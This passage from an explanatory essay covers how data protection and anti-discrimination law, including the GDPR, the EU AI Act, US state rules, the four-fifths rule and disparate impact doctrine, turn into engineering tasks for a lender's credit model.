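The second experiment, with 716 adults, tested whether people objected only to John selling other people's data. In some versions John was a user selling his own data, and in some he was offered movie rentals instead of money. In every version, more than 40% said he should refuse, and more people said so when the data was his own. Nielsen concludes that selling data is taboo, by which she means morally contested, even among people who do it. She concedes that fear of identity theft could explain some of the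 extra reluctance when John sells his own data.

Participants give up no money of their own when they tell an imaginary John to turn down money, so a skeptic could doubt that these answers, too, reflect what people would actually do. An experiment with real personal data and real payments partly addresses that doubt. In *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data*, Wu (2025) found that people became less willing to share their data when the recipient could profit by trading it to someone else.

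These results support Nielsen's distrust of markets more than her confidence in law. On a poster for *Measuring Lay Reactions to Personal Data Markets*, she wrote that minimal legal compliance isn't adequate for fair AI. In March 2025, she gave a talk with Mehdi Arfaoui of the French data protection authority in UMD College of Information's *(Video) Tech Policy Speaker Series* (2025). The abstract describes industries applying the minimum safeguards that satisfy the law without giving consumers meaningful protection.

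Lawmakers can also regulate the wrong thing. More than a dozen US states give people the right to opt out of sales of their data, but some count only exchanges for money as sales. Under those narrower laws, a company could honor every opt-out request and still swap its customers' records with another firm. Nielsen calls the narrower rights "all but toothless". She cites a study of news coverage in which only 17% of the data deals involving large technology firms were one-way sales for money, while 60% were agreements to share. She suspects that legislators chose to regulate sales because voters find them distasteful and companies can easily do without them.

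## Which laws constrain a data model, and how do they become engineering tasks?

The opt-out rights that Nielsen calls toothless are a small part of the law a lender has to follow. In O'Reilly's table of contents, chapter 12 begins with personal data and algorithmic decision-making, which cover most of what a credit model does. The chapter also has headings on health data, federal cybersecurity guidance, tort law, biometrics, facial recognition and chatbots. Antidiscrimination law has no heading there, but the code for two earlier chapters applies it to real data.

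### Personal data and the right to be forgotten

"Personal Data" has headings for the GDPR, the California Consumer Privacy Act and laws on data brokers. The GDPR, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, has applied since 2018 to information about any identifiable person. A company needs a legal basis for using this information, such as consent, a contract, or a "legitimate interest" that the person's interests don't outweigh. It may collect only what it needs and keep it only as long as necessary. People can ask for a copy, correct mistakes, object to some uses and, in some cases, demand deletion.

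An engineer has to record why the lender holds each column, set the column's expiry date, and be able to find every copy of a borrower's record, including copies in backups and old training files.

California's act has given residents similar rights to see and delete their data since 2020, along with the right to opt out of its sale. It exempts information that an older federal financial privacy law covers, including most of what people tell a lender when they apply for a personal loan. The exemption doesn't cover data about the lender's job applicants, so the tables for loan applicants and job applicants may need different treatment even if they are in the same database.

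In the opening of chapter 9 on O'Reilly's site, Nielsen uses Europe's "right to be forgotten" to show that the engineering depends on what a right is for. One possible aim is that everything an organization has said about a data set should hold up after someone's record is gone. She replies that this isn't entirely feasible if, for example, the organization has already published aggregate figures. Suppose Maria asks the lender to delete her record from its debt-relief data. What the engineer has to do depends on the purpose:

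| Purpose of deletion | Engineering task |
|---|---|
| Nobody should be able to read her record | Erase it from databases, shared files and backups |
| Her record should no longer influence decisions | Retrain the model without it |
| Nobody should be able to learn about her indirectly | Limit what the model and published statistics reveal |

Retraining for every request takes a lot of computation. In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed reducing it by splitting the data into parts, training a small model on each, and combining the models' answers. If the lender split 50,000 records into ten parts, it would retrain on about 5,000 after Maria's request. But each small model learns from less data, which can make the combined answer less accurate.

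Erasing Maria's record can even reveal how much she owed. Suppose the lender has published that the program's five members in one town owe $20,000 on average, and after the deletion it updates the average to $18,000 for the remaining four. Anyone who knows that Maria left can work out that she owed 5 × $20,000 − 4 × $18,000, or $28,000.

### When a model counts as personal data

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, but a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, according to Opinion 28/2024. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, issued the opinion in December 2024. Under it, a lender can't deny Maria rights over its trained model merely because the model contains only numbers. The model is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that somebody could extract data about people in the training set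 from the model itself, and that somebody could obtain such data by querying it, on purpose or by accident. Regulators have to consider every method that the company or an outsider is reasonably likely to use.

Under the opinion, results from the attacks in Nielsen's chapter 9 can serve as legal evidence. A company can support its claim by documenting how it reduced the data, which privacy techniques it used in training, and how well the model resisted attacks such as membership inference. The opinion gives no numerical threshold for "insignificant". A lender shouldn't report only an attack's average advantage, because a low average can hide the few people whom the attack identifies with certainty.

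The European Commission tried to narrow the concept of personal data in November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Data would have counted as personal only if the particular company holding it could identify someone. The Commission cited an EU court ruling from September 2025. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that ruling affirmed that data with coded identities can be personal in some circumstances. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the EU's data protection supervisor objected to the change because it would significantly narrow the concept.

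National governments dropped the new definition from their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU announced on October 21 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that part of the idea survives. If the lender replaced names with codes and kept the key, the file wouldn't be personal data for a university that couldn't identify the borrowers. It would become personal data again if the university passed it to someone who could identify them. The university would still have to show that it can't re-identify borrowers from the details left in the file.

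The governments also want the GDPR to state that companies can train AI on personal data on the basis of legitimate interest, without asking for consent, though people could still object. A company that accidentally included health records or other sensitive data in its training set would have to delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs. The campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that this creates "massive loopholes for AI". Cornelißen points out that many companies already rely on legitimate interest, so the amendment would mostly settle a legal dispute about an existing practice.

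Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complains from the opposite side, warning that the regulators who have read the GDPR so broadly would read new exemptions narrowly. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, with negotiations to follow, so engineers still have to build for the existing GDPR.

### Automated decisions and the right to an explanation

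Chapter 12 covers the GDPR and "Proposed US Laws for Algorithms", followed by headings on the right to an explanation, freedom of information and due process. At the start of chapter 8, *Interpretable Models and Explainability Algorithms*, Nielsen argues that these protections matter because arbitrary or opaque decisions threaten everyone subject to them, whatever group they belong to. She divides due process into a right to a good procedure and a right to a reasonable decision.

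Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them similarly seriously, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it with safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A lender that automates loan decisions under either exception therefore needs staff who can see an applicant's data and have the authority to change the result.

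A company can't easily avoid Article 22 by producing scores and leaving the decisions to another company. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring agency, argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The ruling also makes a token human sign-off look risky. An engineer could log how often loan officers overrule the model, because a lender whose officers do so in 3 of 1,000 cases will struggle to show that the officers are making the decisions.

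Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR includes a right to an explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that it doesn't, because the only explicit mention is in the regulation's introductory text, which isn't binding. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that the binding articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and that such information must explain something to be meaningful.

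The court largely settled the matter in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result may be enough, but handing over a complicated formula is not. If a company claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

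Such an explanation is easy to write for the simple points model described earlier. The applicant scored 96 and needed 100, so one more year in her job or $2,000 more in income would have been enough. But she would also learn from it that reporting $2,000 less debt would work, which makes the model easier to game. The lender can't refuse to explain for that reason alone, so it has to verify what applicants report.

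American credit law is narrower, requiring a lender that refuses someone credit to send a notice with the main reasons. Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan note in their textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* that the notice has to explain only the individual decision, while lawyers generally read the GDPR as also requiring some explanation of the overall model. An engineer serving both markets needs a method that can explain both individual decisions and the model as a whole.

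### New rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply even if no customer complains. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their makers must manage risks, check training data, keep logs, write technical documentation and allow for human oversight. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, the date is August 2, 2028.

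One reason for the delay is that the technical standards, which would describe how engineers can comply, are late. Standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the act demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". A lender gains sixteen months but still has to prepare for most of the same duties.

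US states have turned some of the proposals of 2020 into law. In September 2025, California's privacy regulator completed rules on software that fully or largely replaces human judgment in important decisions, including decisions about loans, housing and jobs. Businesses have until January 1, 2027 to give people notice, explain decisions on request and, in many cases, let them opt out. Because of the exemption for financial data, the rules may affect the lender's hiring software more than its credit model.

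Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators then postponed its start from February to June 2026 while businesses pressed for a rewrite. A lender in Colorado should work from the current statute, since many guides describe the 2024 text.

### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

US law recognizes two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, for example by using a higher cutoff for women. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that burdens a protected group more and lacks sufficient justification. EU law similarly distinguishes direct discrimination, which can rarely be justified, from indirect discrimination, which is lawful if the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate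 aim.

Engineers like disparate impact as a legal standard because it seems to come with a numerical threshold. Under the four-fifths rule, a 1978 federal guideline on hiring, a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a sign of disparate impact. If a lender approves 60% of men and 40% of women, the ratio is 40/60, or about 67%, which is below the 80% threshold.

The code for chapter 3 runs this kind of test on a public set of 1,000 German credit records. It groups people by sex and marital status, finds the share of each group with a good credit outcome, and divides by the highest group's share. The lowest ratio is about 0.82, for divorced or separated men, so every group just passes. However, the outcomes show whether people were good or bad credit risks, not whether a bank approved them, so the test doesn't measure a lender's decisions. The groups are also doubtful.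 In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping showed that the standard documentation mislabels the sex and marital status column, and that single men share a code with many of the women.

A second test in the same file checks for discrimination that an overall ratio would miss. Among people with no known savings, it divides the rate of bad outcomes for divorced men by the rate for the whole group. If those rates were 30% and 20%, the result would be 1.5, and an engineer would want to know why divorced men had worse outcomes than other people with no known savings.

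Chapter 4's notebook tries to correct a model that predicts from US census data whether someone has a high income. In the uncorrected model, changing one woman's recorded sex to male raises her predicted chance by almost 10%. Nielsen comments that the model looks unfair or illegal, though she doubts that anyone would use it in a regulated field. She then applies reweighting, which gives each record the weight

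(share of people of that sex × share of people with that outcome) ÷ share of people with both

Suppose 400 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women repaid their loans. Since 60% of all borrowers repaid, each woman who repaid gets a weight of (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ 0.2 = 1.5, and each man who repaid gets 0.75. Men who defaulted get a weight of 2, and women who defaulted get two-thirds. After weighting, 300 men and 300 women have repaid, so the model is less likely to associate repayment with sex.

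Deleting the sex column doesn't fully solve the problem, because other columns can still stand in for sex. Nielsen notes in the notebook that reweighting did slightly better on the ratio than deletion, but that the model would still fail the four-fifths rule.

### Why passing the test doesn't settle the matter

The guideline was written for employers, so lenders use it only by analogy, and even in hiring it isn't a strict rule. The ratio also ignores sample size. If a lender approves six of ten men and four of ten women, the ratio is 0.67, but the gap could easily be due to chance. If it approves 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women, the ratio is a passing 0.84, though chance is no longer a plausible explanation. In 1982 the Supreme Court also ruled that an employer could be liable for a discriminatory test at an earlier stage even if its final numbers were balanced.

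A model can also fail the four-fifths rule and still be legal, because the ratio is only the first of three steps in a hiring case. If the gap is large enough, the employer has to show that its method is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the person suing can win by identifying a less discriminatory method that would have served the employer as well.

Barocas and Selbst argue that a machine learning model passes the second step very easily, since it is built to correlate with the outcome its owner cares about. The law professor Pauline Kim thinks the employment statute could deal with discriminatory models, but only if courts changed their doctrine. Courts require people to identify the specific practice that harmed them, which is hard to do when a model combines hundreds of inputs. An engineer can prepare for either reading by testing several models, recording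 the accuracy and approval gap of each, and writing down why the lender chose the one it did.

Correcting a racial gap in a model's results can carry legal risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had thrown out a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better than Black ones. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment of those who would have been promoted. Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) warn in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* that courts could apply the same reasoning to a company that retrains a model on reweighted data, or picks a less accurate model, to narrow a racial gap.

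Kim reads *Ricci* more narrowly. The firefighters had already spent months preparing for the exam, whereas an employer that changes its method in advance takes nothing from any particular person. On that view, the lender's riskiest option would be a separate cutoff for women, because it uses the applicant's sex to decide each application. Reweighting is safer because it uses sex only in training, and using sex only to compare finished models is safer still. Courts have decided few cases about machine learning, so this ranking is an informed guess.

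### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as possible. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organizations that receive federal money. In June 2026 the department's Office of Legal Counsel issued two opinions. In one, it called the federal guidance on disparate impact in employment unconstitutional. In the other, which matters more to the lender, it concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending, doesn't create disparate impact liability.

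The administration argues on constitutional grounds that liability for unequal results alone pushes employers to make decisions by race. Justice Antonin Scalia made the same point in *Ricci*, writing that the rules "place a racial thumb on the scales". The office would keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover intentional discrimination. Banks and colleagues oppose this view but think the Supreme Court may be moving toward it. In April 2026, the court narrowed a voting rights provision in *Louisiana v. Callais* that Congress had written specifically to cover discriminatory effects.

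Defenders of the disparate impact doctrine reply that intent is the wrong test for software. Banks and colleagues point out that a lender's model can produce a racial gap without anyone intending it, through stand-ins for race such as where people shop. A law against only intentional discrimination would do little about that gap. Bains, in *When Machines Discriminate*, adds that the doctrine gives developers a reason to test for such gaps and helps lenders find good borrowers whom a skewed model would miss.

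That last argument works when the gap comes from error. Banks and colleagues concede that a more accurate model can widen gaps if the groups' circumstances really differ, and that current doctrine offers little guidance on how much accuracy a company should give up.

Neither the president's order nor the legal opinions can repeal a statute, and the opinions don't bind courts. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that it applies to housing, which matters for mortgages. The court has never decided whether it applies to other credit. Bains expects states and private lawsuits to fill the gap. In July 2025, for example, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million, without admitting wrongdoing, over claims including that its underwriting model had unfair effects on Black and Hispanic applicants.

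Private lawsuits are a weaker threat. Barocas and colleagues cite research that found only 4 of every 100 discrimination plaintiffs who litigated to the end won anything. But people have five years to sue under the federal credit law, so a lender could have to defend today's model in court under a different administration, and it would then need its old test results.
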